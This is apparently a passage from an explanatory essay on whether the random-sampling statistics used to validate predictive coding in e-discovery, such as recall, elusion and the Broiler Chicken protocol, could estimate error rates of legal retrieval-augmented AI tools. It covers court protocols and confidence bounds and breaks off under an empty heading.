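# Validating retrieval-grounded AI for high-stakes use with the sampling statistics of e-discovery

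## What are predictive coding and retrieval-grounded AI, and why compare them?

Predictive coding, which lawyers also call technology-assisted review (TAR), uses software that learns from lawyers' decisions about some of the documents in a collection to predict which of the others are likely to matter to a lawsuit. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way to build systems that answer questions. The system first fetches passages from a collection, and a language model (a program that has learned from a large amount of text to produce more of it) then writes an answer from them. Predictive coding sorts documents into two groups, while a legal RAG tool writes prose with citations. Lawyers who use predictive coding commonly estimate what it missed by having people read a random sample, but vendors sell legal RAG tools without comparable evidence.

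### Discovery and the volume of documents

Discovery is how each side in a lawsuit obtains information that the other side controls. One party serves requests that describe the documents it wants. The other searches its own files for documents that fit, called responsive documents, and hands them over, except for material such as confidential communications with its lawyers. Litigants argue about proof that a search was good enough partly because the search is done by the opponent of the party that wants the results.

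When records were on paper, a lawyer could often pick out the few filing cabinets that mattered, but email ended that. *Managing Discovery of Electronic Information* (Hedges, Rothstein and Wiggins, 2017), a guide for American federal judges, estimates that an organisation with 100 employees handles nearly 2.5 million messages a year. At an assumed fifty messages an hour, one reviewer would need 50,000 hours to read them, or about twenty-five working years.

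Lawyers first relied on keyword searches, in which reviewers read only the documents that contained a listed term. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 test of this method by David Blair and M. E. Maron. Lawyers and paralegals searched a collection about a train accident for 51 topics, refining each search until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average, they had found 20%. Because 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, the results looked good, and nothing in them showed that the searches had missed most of the relevant documents.

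Predictive coding replaces the word list with a model that reviewers train by example. In the version that Grossman and Cormack favour, continuous active learning, a reviewer starts with one or more responsive documents. The software breaks every document in the collection into features such as words, phrases and fragments of words. One common algorithm, logistic regression, works out how well each feature separates responsive documents from the rest and combines these estimates into a probability for each document. Reviewers read the documents with the highest scores and mark each as responsive or not. The software recalculates with the new decisions, and the cycle repeats until the top of the ranking holds very little that is responsive. Grossman and Cormack (2018), in *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, give a simple stopping rule: reviewers may stop once their "no" decisions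 outnumber their "yes" decisions by more than 1,000. (The two developed continuous active learning and hold trademarks in the name, so their ranking of it above its rivals comes from an interested party.)

Another way to run the software is to have reviewers label a few thousand documents and let it label the rest. The party may then hand over the result without further reading. Someone must choose the cut-off score above which a document counts as responsive. A lower cut-off catches more responsive documents but also lets in more irrelevant ones.

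Either way, nobody plans to read the many remaining documents that the software scored too low. Practitioners call this excluded pool the null set.

### Counting what a review finds and misses

Suppose a collection of 100,000 documents, in which 2,000 are responsive. The numbers are invented.

| | Responsive | Not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 1,600 | 900 | 2,500 |
| Excluded pool | 400 | 97,100 | 97,500 |
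| Whole collection | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Four ratios describe the table:

- Richness is the share of the whole collection that is responsive: 2,000 of 100,000, or 2%.
- Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the process found: 1,600 of 2,000, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of the selected documents that are in fact responsive: 1,600 of 2,500, or 64%.
- The elusion rate is the share of the excluded pool that is responsive: 400 of 97,500, or about 0.4%.

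This review missed one in five responsive documents, even though its elusion rate was only 0.4%. Because only 2% of the collection is responsive, a process that selected nothing would have an elusion rate of just 2%. When responsive documents are scarce, every elusion rate is small, and it means little until someone works out how many missed documents it represents.

Raising recall tends to lower precision, and vice versa, and a high figure for one can hide a low figure for the other. Grossman and Cormack note that in an American antitrust case about air fares, one defendant's production had a recall of 97% but a precision of 17%. Only about 600,000 of the 3.5 million documents the defendant handed over were responsive. The other side received nearly all the documents it had asked for, mixed with about five times as many that it had not.

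In a real case nobody knows the first two columns of the table. The party knows only that it selected 2,500 documents and left out 97,500, and must estimate the rest. Grossman and Cormack describe drawing random samples from both groups, shuffling them together and giving them to an independent reviewer who does not know which group each document came from. If a sample of 1,000 excluded documents contains four responsive ones, the best estimate for the whole excluded pool is 0.4% of 97,500, or 390 missed documents. This figure is uncertain because another sample would give a slightly different result and because competent reviewers disagree about what is relevant.

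Measured recall also depends on which part of the process the sample covers. Suppose keywords catch 85% of the responsive documents, the software picks out 85% of those, and human reviewers recognise 85% of the responsive documents that reach them. A test of the software alone would show a recall of 85%, but the recall of the whole review, from the full collection to the documents handed over, is 85% × 85% × 85%, or 61%. Grossman and Cormack insist on this end-to-end figure because the requesting party receives only what survives every stage. A RAG system also works in stages, so testing one stage alone can overstate how well the whole system performs.

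### How a RAG system answers, and how it fails

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training. That may be enough for a famous case, but for an obscure one the model may invent a plausible name, date or whole judgment. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's online database of such decisions, records that lawyers for an injured passenger used ChatGPT for their research and filed a submission citing at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side asked about them, the lawyers supplied copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

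RAG is meant to turn this closed-book exam into an open-book one. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study of commercial legal research tools, describes two steps. In the first, retrieval, the system compares the user's question with the documents in a database, by keyword or by embedding, and picks out the closest matches. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, so that similar passages have similar lists. In the second step, generation, the system puts the question and the retrieved text in the model's prompt, and the model writes an answer from both. If a user asks for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the system looks up the case and passes the record to the model, which no longer has to rely on memory.

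Both retrieval and generation can go wrong, as one exchange in the study shows. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI, a research assistant that LexisNexis introduced in October 2023, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge who is a legal in-joke. Retrieval should have returned nothing, but it returned an unrelated 2010 decision by a federal court in Virginia. The generated answer presented the decision as Wilgarten's, then implied that a Judge Ellis had written it. The actual author was a Judge Brinkema, who was dealing with an earlier ruling by Ellis. The decision wasn't notable either, since it was unpublished and only one later opinion outside its own litigation had cited it.

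The citation was genuine, though. Anyone who checked only whether the case existed would have passed the answer.

Retrieval is harder in law than in many other fields because most retrieval systems look for similar text, but which rule applies depends on the jurisdiction, the date and sometimes special conditions. A passage can match the question almost word for word and still come from the wrong state, or from before a higher court changed the law.

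### What counts as a hallucination

People in the industry use "hallucination" to mean different things. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes or regulations, while another meant any answer that sounds plausible and is completely false. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, but this is true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that, under the narrow usage, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would be free of hallucinations.

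Their own scheme has two criteria for judging an answer, and the first is correctness. An answer is correct if it is factually right and relevant to the question, and incorrect if it contains any factual inaccuracy. They record a refusal if the tool declines to answer or offers something irrelevant. They count a partial answer as correct if what it contains is true.

Only correct answers are then assessed for groundedness, meaning the relation between the answer and its sources. An answer is grounded if its key factual statements validly cite relevant legal documents. It is misgrounded if they have citations but misinterpret the source or cite one that does not apply, and ungrounded if they have no citations. Suppose a user asks whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. "Yes", with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, is correct and grounded. "Yes", with a citation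 to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is correct and misgrounded. "Yes" with no citation is correct and ungrounded.

Under this definition, a hallucination is an answer that is either incorrect or misgrounded. Ungrounded answers are not hallucinations because they assert nothing false, and the researchers class them with refusals as incomplete. The definition depends more on what an answer says than on what it leaves out, so an answer that omits the controlling case still counts as correct and grounded if it says nothing untrue and cites its other sources properly.

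Computer scientists often use "grounded" in another sense, for an answer that follows the text the system retrieved, whether or not that text was the right one. Lexis+ AI gave the researchers an example when it answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It linked to another case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which describes *Casey*. *Reynolds* is real and no court has overturned it. An evaluator who checked only whether the answer followed *Reynolds* could have marked it as grounded, although the standard it stated was no longer good law. That check measures generation but leaves out retrieval, much as a recall figure for the software alone leaves out the keyword search. From here on, "grounded" has the legal sense, which covers both retrieval and generation.

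### Can one supply the other?

Document review, then, has an accepted way to estimate its errors, and generated answers do not. Can the first supply the second?

The question matters now because false authorities keep reaching the courts. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that by late November 2026 Damien Charlotin, who keeps the database with the *Mata* entry, had identified 2,334 cases involving hallucinated material. Lawyers have to check what these tools write, but have no measured error rate for judging how much checking is enough.

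The count covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, usually fake citations, along with some in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. New cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline and told Robert that he does not think there are that many cases, all things considered. He may well be right about invented citations. But his list cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because it contains only what a court noticed and nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. An invented case is the easiest error to notice, because a search for it finds nothing, while someone has to read a real case to discover that it does not support the point.

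In *From Process to Evidence*, an analysis of New York's court rules on AI, Williams (2026) makes a serious argument that the comparison fails from the start. Predictive coding works on a fixed and finite set of documents, so the denominator of every rate is known. A generated document is a single piece of writing, not a draw from a population. Williams concludes that statistical methods therefore "do not apply" and that a judgment about one output does not generalise to others.

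This objection is right about a single brief. It is also right about a single email in the excluded pool, since an elusion rate of 0.4% cannot show whether that email is responsive. But sampling in document review describes the whole pool, and a research tool in daily use also produces a pool, such as all the answers it gave to one firm last month. Anyone who can draw a random sample of those answers and have them judged can use the same arithmetic to estimate the share that is wrong. The objection therefore doesn't rule out the method, but it does show that somebody must first define which answers make up the pool. In a lawsuit, the parties largely do this when they settle whose files to search.

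Another of Williams's points is harder to answer. A reader can check an error of commission, such as a fabricated citation or a misstated holding, because it is on the page, but can find an error of omission, such as a missing authority, only by redoing the research. The searchers in 1985 had the same problem, since their results looked fine. Document review avoids this problem because the missed documents are all in one excluded pool, and anyone with access can sample that pool and judge the sample against the same request. For a generated answer, the corresponding pool is everything in the legal database that the answer did not cite, and what counts as relevant changes with every question.

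Validation also serves different purposes in the two fields. Grossman and Cormack advised practitioners to validate their own reviews, at a time when no organisation certified predictive coding tools or the protocols for checking them. A validation sample in a lawsuit is evidence about one finished review of one collection, but a law firm that buys a research tool wants to know how it will perform on future questions.

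## What sampling protocols have courts accepted for predictive coding?

Until 2012, many American lawyers held back from predictive coding because no judge had approved it. Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, gave what appears to be the first approval in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (Peck, 2012). Five women had sued the advertising group Publicis and its public relations subsidiary, MSL, for sex discrimination, and MSL had about three million emails to search. Both sides had already agreed that MSL could use predictive coding, but they disagreed about how MSL would use it and how to tell whether it had worked.

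MSL's lawyers planned to train the software on a random sample of 2,399 emails and several thousand more documents found with keywords. They would then correct it over seven rounds, reading at least 500 documents in each. Finally, they would read a random sample of 2,399 documents that the software had rejected, to check that none were highly relevant. MSL promised to show the plaintiffs everything its lawyers read, relevant or not, except privileged documents such as confidential messages to its lawyers.

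MSL also wanted to limit its review in advance to the 40,000 top-ranked documents, at an estimated $5 each. Peck refused, calling this a "pig in a poke" because nobody yet knew how many relevant documents ranked lower. The plaintiffs complained that nobody had said how many relevant documents the final sample could contain before MSL failed the test. Peck would not set that number in advance either. He reasoned that a single "hot" document in the sample might force MSL to retrain the software, while several that added nothing to the case might not matter, and that he could tell which only when he had the results.

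The plaintiffs also argued that the method had to meet the standard that American courts apply to scientific experts at trial. Peck held that this standard governs what experts may tell a jury, not how a party looks for documents. The rules of discovery require a reasonable search at a cost proportionate to the case. He compared the software with paying people to read three million emails and with searching by keyword, which he likened to the children's game "Go Fish". He did not endorse any vendor or product. Judicial approval of predictive coding therefore never meant that the software had passed a scientific test.

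*District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding* reports that a district judge upheld the rulings that April. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) cites a Virginia state court that also allowed predictive coding that month, and a federal court in New York that called its acceptance "black letter law" in 2015. (Three of the article's five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software.) Courts in Ireland, England and Australia approved predictive coding in 2015 and 2016.

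In January 2021, Grossman and Cormack looked for a body that set standards for predictive coding tools and found that nobody certified them. The international standard for e-discovery, ISO/IEC 27050, did not cover how to measure whether review software works. This gap matters because the early evidence covered only some of the software on sale. Courts relied on a 2011 study in which the same two researchers found that two particular methods did at least as well as people reading every document. Most of the other methods in the government-run trials behind that study gave inferior results, but vendors relabelled existing products as technology-assisted review and cited the study as proof that they worked.

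Grossman and Cormack compare validating predictive coding to evaluating surgery. A patient wants a surgeon whose procedure has worked well for similar patients, and also wants tests after the operation. Few vendors had put their products through anything like a clinical trial, so courts have had to rely on tests done after the document review.

### The Broiler Chicken protocol

The version of that test that others have copied comes from Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*. Buyers of chicken had accused the largest American producers of restricting supply to keep prices high. *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost*, an article from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, says the case had nearly 30 defendants and almost a decade of conduct to investigate. Jeffrey Gilbert, the magistrate judge, appointed Maura Grossman, of Grossman and Cormack, as special master,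 an outside expert who handles disputes for the court. Her name appears at the end of the order.

Under the order, a party that chose predictive coding first had to name its software and vendor. It also had to describe in general terms how it would train the software, what kinds of documents it would leave out and how it would control quality. The other side then had seven days to raise concerns. Validation came at the end, once the party reasonably believed that it had found substantially all the responsive documents that it had to hand over:

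1. The party divides its collection into three groups: documents that the review marked as responsive, documents that a human reviewer marked as not responsive, and documents that nobody read because of the software's predictions.
2. It draws 500 documents at random from the first group, 500 from the second and 2,000 from the third.
3. It mixes all 3,000 together and gives them to a subject expert, a lawyer who knows the case and the requests. The expert marks each one as responsive or not, without knowing which group it came from or how anyone marked it before.
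4. The party gives the other side and the special master a table of all 3,000 documents, with the group and the expert's decision for each. It adds a copy of every responsive document in the sample that it had missed, unless the document is privileged, and an estimate of recall.
5. The two sides negotiate over whether the review is substantially complete. If the rejected documents still include a substantial number of responsive ones that are neither marginal nor duplicates, the party goes back to reviewing and later repeats the validation as needed. If the sides cannot agree, the special master decides, and either of them may take the matter to the judge.

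Reviewers need to work blind because, as Grossman and Cormack note, knowing which group a document came from influences them whatever their motives. But a blind reviewer may still not be independent. Gilbert let each party choose its own expert, even a lawyer who had worked on the original review. If that lawyer reads the requests too narrowly, the same reading can shape both the review and the test of it, and the recall estimate will be too high.

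The requesting party has little chance to catch this. MSL had agreed to show its opponents the irrelevant documents too, but under Gilbert's order the requesting party can read only the documents that the expert accepted, and sees just a line in a table for each one the expert rejected.

The test does not depend on how the software works, so the protocol applies equally when people have read every document without software. In that case there is no third group, and the party draws 2,500 documents from those its reviewers rejected, for the same total of 3,000.

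### Working out the recall estimate

Suppose a party has 1.3 million documents and the expert's decisions come out as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Group | Documents | Sampled | Responsive in the sample | Estimated responsive in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 100,000 | 500 | 450 | 90,000 |
| Marked not responsive by a reviewer | 200,000 | 500 | 25 | 10,000 |
| Never read | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 10,000 |

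Each estimate is the size of the group multiplied by the share of its sample that the expert called responsive. For the first group, that is 100,000 × 450 ÷ 500, or 90,000. The estimate of recall is therefore:

90,000 ÷ (90,000 + 10,000 + 10,000) = 90,000 ÷ 110,000, or about 82%.

Adding up the sampled documents without scaling them would give a recall of 450/495, or 91%. This is too high because each sampled document stands for 200 others in the first group, 400 in the second and 500 in the third, so the 20 responsive documents found in the unread group represent 10,000. If the expert had found 40 there instead, that group's elusion rate would have risen only from 1% to 2%, but recall would have dropped to 75%.

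The separate groups also help show where the errors occurred. Here the human reviewers missed as many responsive documents as the software did, so retraining the software would fix only half the problem.

An estimate of 82% is slightly above the range of about 70% to 80% that Gilbert's order describes as consistent with an adequate review, but under the order the number alone does not decide the matter. A review with a somewhat lower figure may be adequate, and one with a higher figure may not be, depending on what it missed. The party can probably stop if the 20 missed documents are all copies of one delivery schedule, but probably not if one of them is an email in which two competitors discuss prices.

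Ahmadia and colleagues likewise call it a misconception that a review is complete when recall reaches 75% or 80%. They argue that the right target depends on what is at stake. Software vendors have an obvious interest in avoiding a pass mark, but judges have also been reluctant to set one. In 2024, in litigation over sexual assaults on Uber passengers, a federal court in California required the company to disclose its recall and richness but declined to specify a percentage for either.

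Lawyers still use the range as an informal benchmark. Grossman and Cormack explain that when two competent teams review the same documents, each marks as responsive only about 70% of what the other does, so a careful reviewer scored against another can expect a recall of about 70%. The figure is meaningful only if an independent person judged the sample blind, because a party that scores its review against its own earlier decisions can report 70% for much worse work.

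### Which losses should the estimate count?

The 82% covers only the documents left after keyword searches, a set that Gilbert's protocol assumes is complete. The order did let the requesting party ask for some people's email to skip those searches. If the searches had discarded 30% of the responsive documents, the review as a whole would have found only about 57% of all responsive documents.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, in *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (2020), kept that assumption but simplified the rest. Its order divides the documents into those the review marked as responsive and everything else. The party samples 300 documents from the first group, then samples enough from the second to give the recall estimate a margin of error of no more than three percentage points either way, with a cap of 2,500 documents. The order therefore sets a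 target precision, whereas Gilbert fixed the amount of work, but the cap can keep the party from reaching that target. With the invented figures above, a three-point margin would take a sample of nearly 6,000 from the second group, so the party would stop at 2,500 and report a margin of about four and a half points. Because the order also merges documents rejected by people with those rejected by software, the samples can't show which of the two missed the responsive documents.

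The keyword stage came to a head in a dispute over chemicals used to make polyurethane foam. Francis (2021), in *In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation*, was a special master who had to advise the court on two rival protocols for more than ten million documents. The defendants proposed to:

- thin the collection with keywords, then estimate the richness of what was left from a random sample;
- review with continuous active learning until they had found 70% of the responsive documents which that estimate implied;
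- sample the unread documents to check that they had really reached 70%, and resume the review if they had not.

Francis gave an example of how the last step could catch an error. If reviewers estimate from the first sample that there are 3,000 responsive documents, they pause after finding 2,100. If a sample of the 30,000 unread documents then shows that 5% are responsive, another 1,500 remain. Recall is 2,100 ÷ 3,600, or 58%, and the review has to continue.

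The plaintiffs wanted something close to the chicken protocol, with a fourth sample drawn from the documents that the keywords had removed. They also wanted a fixed stopping rule that would require the defendants to keep reviewing at least until the last two batches contained no more than 5% to 10% responsive documents, none of them new or more than marginally relevant.

Francis recommended that the court reject both. He called it "plainly unreasonable" to measure recall for the software alone, because if the keywords and the software each had a recall of 70%, a party could report 70% after producing 49% of the responsive documents. Grossman and Cormack point to an earlier, more forgiving decision in litigation over Biomet hip implants in 2013. The judge found that the process had missed a "comparatively modest number" of documents, even though the keywords alone had a recall of about 60%.

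He thought the plaintiffs' protocol required too much, partly because it counted human reviewers' mistakes. Courts generally had not required this, he wrote, perhaps because it is too late to correct those mistakes by the time anyone calculates recall, and a responsible party checks its reviewers as they work. He accepted that leaving the mistakes out inflates recall, and he suggested raising the threshold to compensate, so that if 70% is reasonable with reviewer error included, perhaps 72% or 75% would be reasonable without it.

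This is the weakest part of the report. In the invented example, the defendants' formula would count all 100,000 documents marked responsive as correct, ignore the 10,000 that reviewers wrongly rejected, and give 100,000 ÷ 110,000, or 91%. The true estimate is nine points lower. Nobody could know how far to raise the threshold without sampling the reviewers' decisions, which the plaintiffs had asked for and Gilbert's order had already required.

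Grossman and Cormack have since published their own model protocol. Its estimate reflects reviewers' mistakes and includes the documents that keyword filters removed. The samples total 2,400 documents when a party uses no keywords, a number they chose because lawyers are used to reading about that many.

| Protocol | Marked responsive | Rejected by a reviewer | Never read because of the software | Removed by keywords |
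|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilbert | 500 | 500 | 2,000 | None |
| U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia | 300 | Up to 2,500, together with the unread documents | Included in the previous figure | None |
| Plaintiffs' proposal rejected by Francis | 500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Model by Grossman and Cormack | 400 | 400 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

These four protocols are not independent endorsements of the method. Grossman was the special master in the chicken case and the plaintiffs' expert in the chemicals case, and the peanut order repeats whole sentences of the chicken order, including the one about 70% to 80%. The chicken and peanut courts ordered essentially the same protocol, and in the chemicals case Francis advised the court not to impose another.

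### A low elusion rate that settled nothing

Many parties do less than this and sample only the excluded pool. Special master Favro's July 2023 order in *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, a patent dispute in the same federal district as the chicken case, shows what can go wrong. Deal Genius had searched its email with keywords, not predictive coding, but the arithmetic is the same.

Favro calls elusion testing standard practice and says the usual sample has 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error, which comes to between 1,000 and 2,400 documents. Deal Genius read 2,397 documents from an excluded pool of 590,706 and found two relevant ones. The elusion rate was 0.08%, far below the 2% Favro gives as an example of a benchmark parties might agree on. But a margin of two percentage points on a pool of that size is nearly 12,000 documents.

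O2COOL then asked for one more search, using the names of two people. It returned 28 documents, and Deal Genius conceded that all of them were relevant. A slightly broader search returned 18 more, or 50 counting attachments and related messages, and Deal Genius refused to review them.

Favro ordered Deal Genius to review them. The sample had included none of the 28 documents, which he took as a reason to doubt the elusion test. He also noted that Deal Genius had exported two people's entire mailboxes, which filled the pool with email from outside the relevant years and made the sample less likely to include relevant documents.

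His order was sensible, but the sample had worked as it should. Any particular document had about a 0.4% chance of being in it, so a sound random sample would miss all 28 about nine times in ten. The low percentage also made it easy to overlook how many relevant documents probably remained. Two in 2,397 imply nearly 500 in the whole pool (Favro, using a later and larger count of the pool, made it about 530), and Deal Genius had produced only 54 documents in that round. Padding the pool with old email had also made the elusion rate look better, since every irrelevant message lowers the rate without recovering any missed documents.

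### Who has to prove what

Parties that hold the documents have good arguments against having to test their searches before anyone has shown that something is missing. They know their own files best, and courts generally let them choose how to search, and have even refused to make a party use predictive coding when it preferred keywords. The rules also entitle an opponent only to responsive documents, while a sample of the excluded pool consists almost entirely of irrelevant ones. Francis writes that some courts are "understandably reluctant" for this reason to order the review of such a sample, at least until someone has shown a deficiency in the production.

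Waiting for the requesting party to show a deficiency is a problem because that party cannot see the excluded documents. Even the searchers in the 1985 study, who had access to the whole collection, badly overestimated how many of the relevant documents they had found, and an opponent who receives only the results has less to go on. O2COOL could point to a gap because it knew two names to search for, but a party that doesn't know who was involved has no names to suggest.

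In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt*, a 2018 federal case in Illinois, the parties disagreed over whether the defendant had to run an elusion test at the end of its review or the plaintiff first had to identify gaps in the production, according to Ahmadia and colleagues. The judge ruled in favor of testing and called validation and quality assurance "fundamental principles" of producing electronic documents. Francis reached the same conclusion from the duty to make a reasonable inquiry. He reasoned that someone who looks through a paper file in a simple case need not test the search afterwards, but a party that uses software to search hundreds of thousands of documents must, even if it searches by keyword. On this view, the party has to validate its search even if no one has shown a defect, but it may choose any reasonable method.

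Francis also suggested a way to learn more without showing irrelevant documents to an opponent. Continuous active learning puts the documents most likely to be relevant first, so the last few batches reviewed indicate what the next would contain. The party can reasonably stop if those batches hold only routine invoices, but should continue if they still hold important emails. Francis faulted the defendants for ignoring this evidence. The last batches cannot replace a random sample, because relevant documents of a kind the software has failed to recognise will be ranked near the bottom and never appear in them.

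Gilbert's order addresses much of the objection about irrelevant documents, since the requesting party receives copies only of responsive ones. The work is also modest, since an expert would need about 60 hours to review 3,000 documents at the fifty messages an hour that the guide for federal judges assumes. A party that finds this disproportionate can ask for a smaller sample.

More recent disputes have mostly been about details. In 2024 a federal court in California, handling claims that social media harmed adolescents, ordered each side to take "reasonable steps" to validate its review but did not specify the steps. In the Uber litigation, the parties agreed that the company would disclose its recall but fought over whether it also had to disclose the counts behind the figure, which anyone else would need to check it. In litigation over insulin prices in 2025, Ahmadia and colleagues report,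 both sides accepted that a validation process was necessary and asked the court to decide which documents it should cover.

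## How much can a random sample prove?

The disputes over protocols were mostly about how many documents to sample and from which groups, which is a separate question from what a sample proves. If an expert reads 300 excluded documents and finds none responsive, the estimated elusion rate is zero. But a large pool could still hold thousands of responsive documents, because a sample of 300 will often miss something rare. A more useful number is the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the sample, which statisticians call an upper confidence bound.

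### Samples with no errors, or a few

Suppose that 5% of the documents in a very large pool are responsive. Each random draw has a 95% chance of being nonresponsive, so the chance that 59 in a row are nonresponsive is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. At any higher rate, the chance is smaller. If a reviewer concludes that the rate is under 5% whenever 59 random draws include no responsive documents, they will wrongly pass a pool where the rate is 5% or higher less than one time in twenty.

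For a clean sample of n items, the 95% bound is the rate p at which (1 − p)^n falls to 0.05:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same answer. The items can be anything that an assessor marks as right or wrong.

If the sample contains errors, the reasoning is the same but the arithmetic is longer. For k errors, the bound is the highest rate at which a sample of that size would still contain k or fewer errors at least 5% of the time. C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published this method in 1934, and statisticians call it exact because it uses the true binomial probabilities (those for repeated independent draws) instead of an approximation. It gives these sample sizes:

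| Claim at 95% confidence | No errors found | One error found | Two errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Under 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Under 0.1% | about 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

Lowering the upper bound on an error rate tenfold takes about ten times the sample, and finding one error instead of none raises the required sample size by more than half. The upper bound can also be far above the estimate. Deal Genius found two relevant documents in a sample of 2,397, which implied nearly 500 in its excluded pool, but the 95% upper bound is 0.26%, or about 1,550 documents.

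The 95% describes the method, not any particular pool. In *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, Webber (2012) explains that the true rate is fixed and either lies within the bound or does not. The sample varies, and if someone drew many samples and calculated a bound from each, at least 95% of the bounds would hold.

The binomial formula applies when every draw has the same odds. In a finite collection, the odds change slightly with each draw because nobody reads the same document twice. The hypergeometric distribution accounts for this, and the difference matters when the sample is a large part of the pool. Suppose an expert reads a random 400 documents from a pool of 500 and finds none that are responsive. If the pool held two responsive documents, the chance that both were among the 100 unread ones would be 100/500 × 99/499, or 4%. The expert can therefore say with 95% confidence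 that at most one remains, whereas the binomial formula would allow three.

When the sample is a small part of the pool, the pool's size hardly affects the bound on the rate, but it does affect how many documents that rate represents. A clean sample of 299 supports a claim of fewer than 100 missed documents in a pool of 10,000, but fewer than 100,000 in a pool of ten million.

### Why a low elusion rate can hide poor recall

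A bound on elusion alone does not bound recall, because recall also depends on how many responsive documents the review found. At an elusion rate of 1%, a review that excludes a million documents misses 10,000 responsive ones. Its recall is 90% if it found 90,000 responsive documents, but only 50% if it found 10,000.

Lilith Bat-Leah, an e-discovery consultant, works through a similar pair of cases in ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*. In both, reviewers sample 383 of 100,000 unread documents and find five responsive ones, so probably between 400 and 3,000 of the unread documents are responsive. Recall would be about 91% to 99% for a review that had already found 30,000 responsive documents, but about 57% to 91% for one that had found 4,000.

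She proposes starting from the recall target and working backwards to the sample size. A party that has found 4,000 documents and wants to show at least 75% recall can have missed at most 1,333 (4,000 ÷ 0.75 − 4,000), or 1.33% of the unread pool. By her calculation, a sample of 1,078 documents from that pool supports the claim if it contains no more than seven responsive documents. If it contains three, the party has probably missed between 60 and 810, which would put its recall between 83% and 99%.

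Good software can make a low elusion rate more misleading. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) studies the same problem in medicine and computer science, where researchers screen thousands of papers for the few that bear on a question. It compares two screenings in which 2% of the unread papers are relevant. In one, the software worked well and 74% of the papers people read were relevant, compared with 26% in the other. The better software leaves more papers unread, so 2% of them amounts to more missed papers and recall is lower. Even an exact elusion rate is therefore not enough on its own to decide when to stop.

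An elusion sample also leaves out documents that human reviewers wrongly rejected, as the defendants' formula did in the chemicals case. In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, Douglas Forrest, who has advised plaintiffs in the Uber and insulin litigation, cites a 2024 comparison by Grossman, Cormack and three colleagues on 169,000 real documents. In that comparison, one elusion-based estimate of recall fell from 94% to 65% when the sample also covered the documents that people had read. In April 2025 the judge in the insulin case refused to accept an elusion sample alone and ordered the *Broiler Chicken* protocol.

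### The habitual sample of about 400

Lawyers commonly ask their review software for a sample with "95% confidence and a 5% margin of error". The software usually returns a sample size just under 400, which is enough to estimate any share of the documents being sampled to within about five percentage points. Many lawyers then assume their recall figure has the same margin.

Recall is a share of the responsive documents only, so the margin of error on a recall estimate depends on how many responsive documents the sample contains. In the first part of her ACEDS article, Bat-Leah takes a sample of 383 documents from the whole collection, of which 123 are responsive. The software had found 92 of those, so estimated recall is 75%. The effective sample size is 123, which gives a 95% range of 66% to 82%. If only eight of the 383 are responsive and the software found six, estimated recall is again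 75%, but the range is 35% to 97%. She estimates that a five-point margin in the second case would require a sample of between 9,500 and 38,000 documents.

She advises basing decisions on the lower end of the range. That is sound, but her reason, that every value in the range is equally likely, is wrong. Values near 75% fit the sample better than values at either end, though the sample does not rule out the ends.

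Drawing a sample of the same size from the excluded pool has a different drawback. If all 383 sampled documents are irrelevant, the upper bound on elusion is 0.78%. That is much smaller than a five-point margin, but in a pool of a million documents it could still mean about 7,800 missed relevant documents.

To determine how large a sample should be, The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)*, a 2023 guide from an AI policy group and an engineers' association, lists every result that a given design could produce. A sample of 400 selected and 800 excluded documents has 401 × 801, or 321,201, possible results. The guide keeps those with an estimated recall of at least 60%, since nobody would submit a worse review for approval, and calculates the margin of error for each. When richness is between 3% and 5%, the median margin is 11.7 points either way,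 so an estimated recall of 75% could mean a true recall anywhere from 63% to 87%.

The guide recommends sampling 2,230 documents from the excluded pool when richness is 10% or more, 5,080 when it is 3% to 5%, and 12,050 when it is below 1%. Even these sizes depend on a standard that the guide relaxes as responsive documents become scarcer. In the richest collections, every possible margin must be within five points, while in the poorest, only half must be within ten. The 2,000 unread documents in the *Broiler Chicken* protocol are slightly fewer than the smallest recommendation.

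### Plus-or-minus margins that are too narrow

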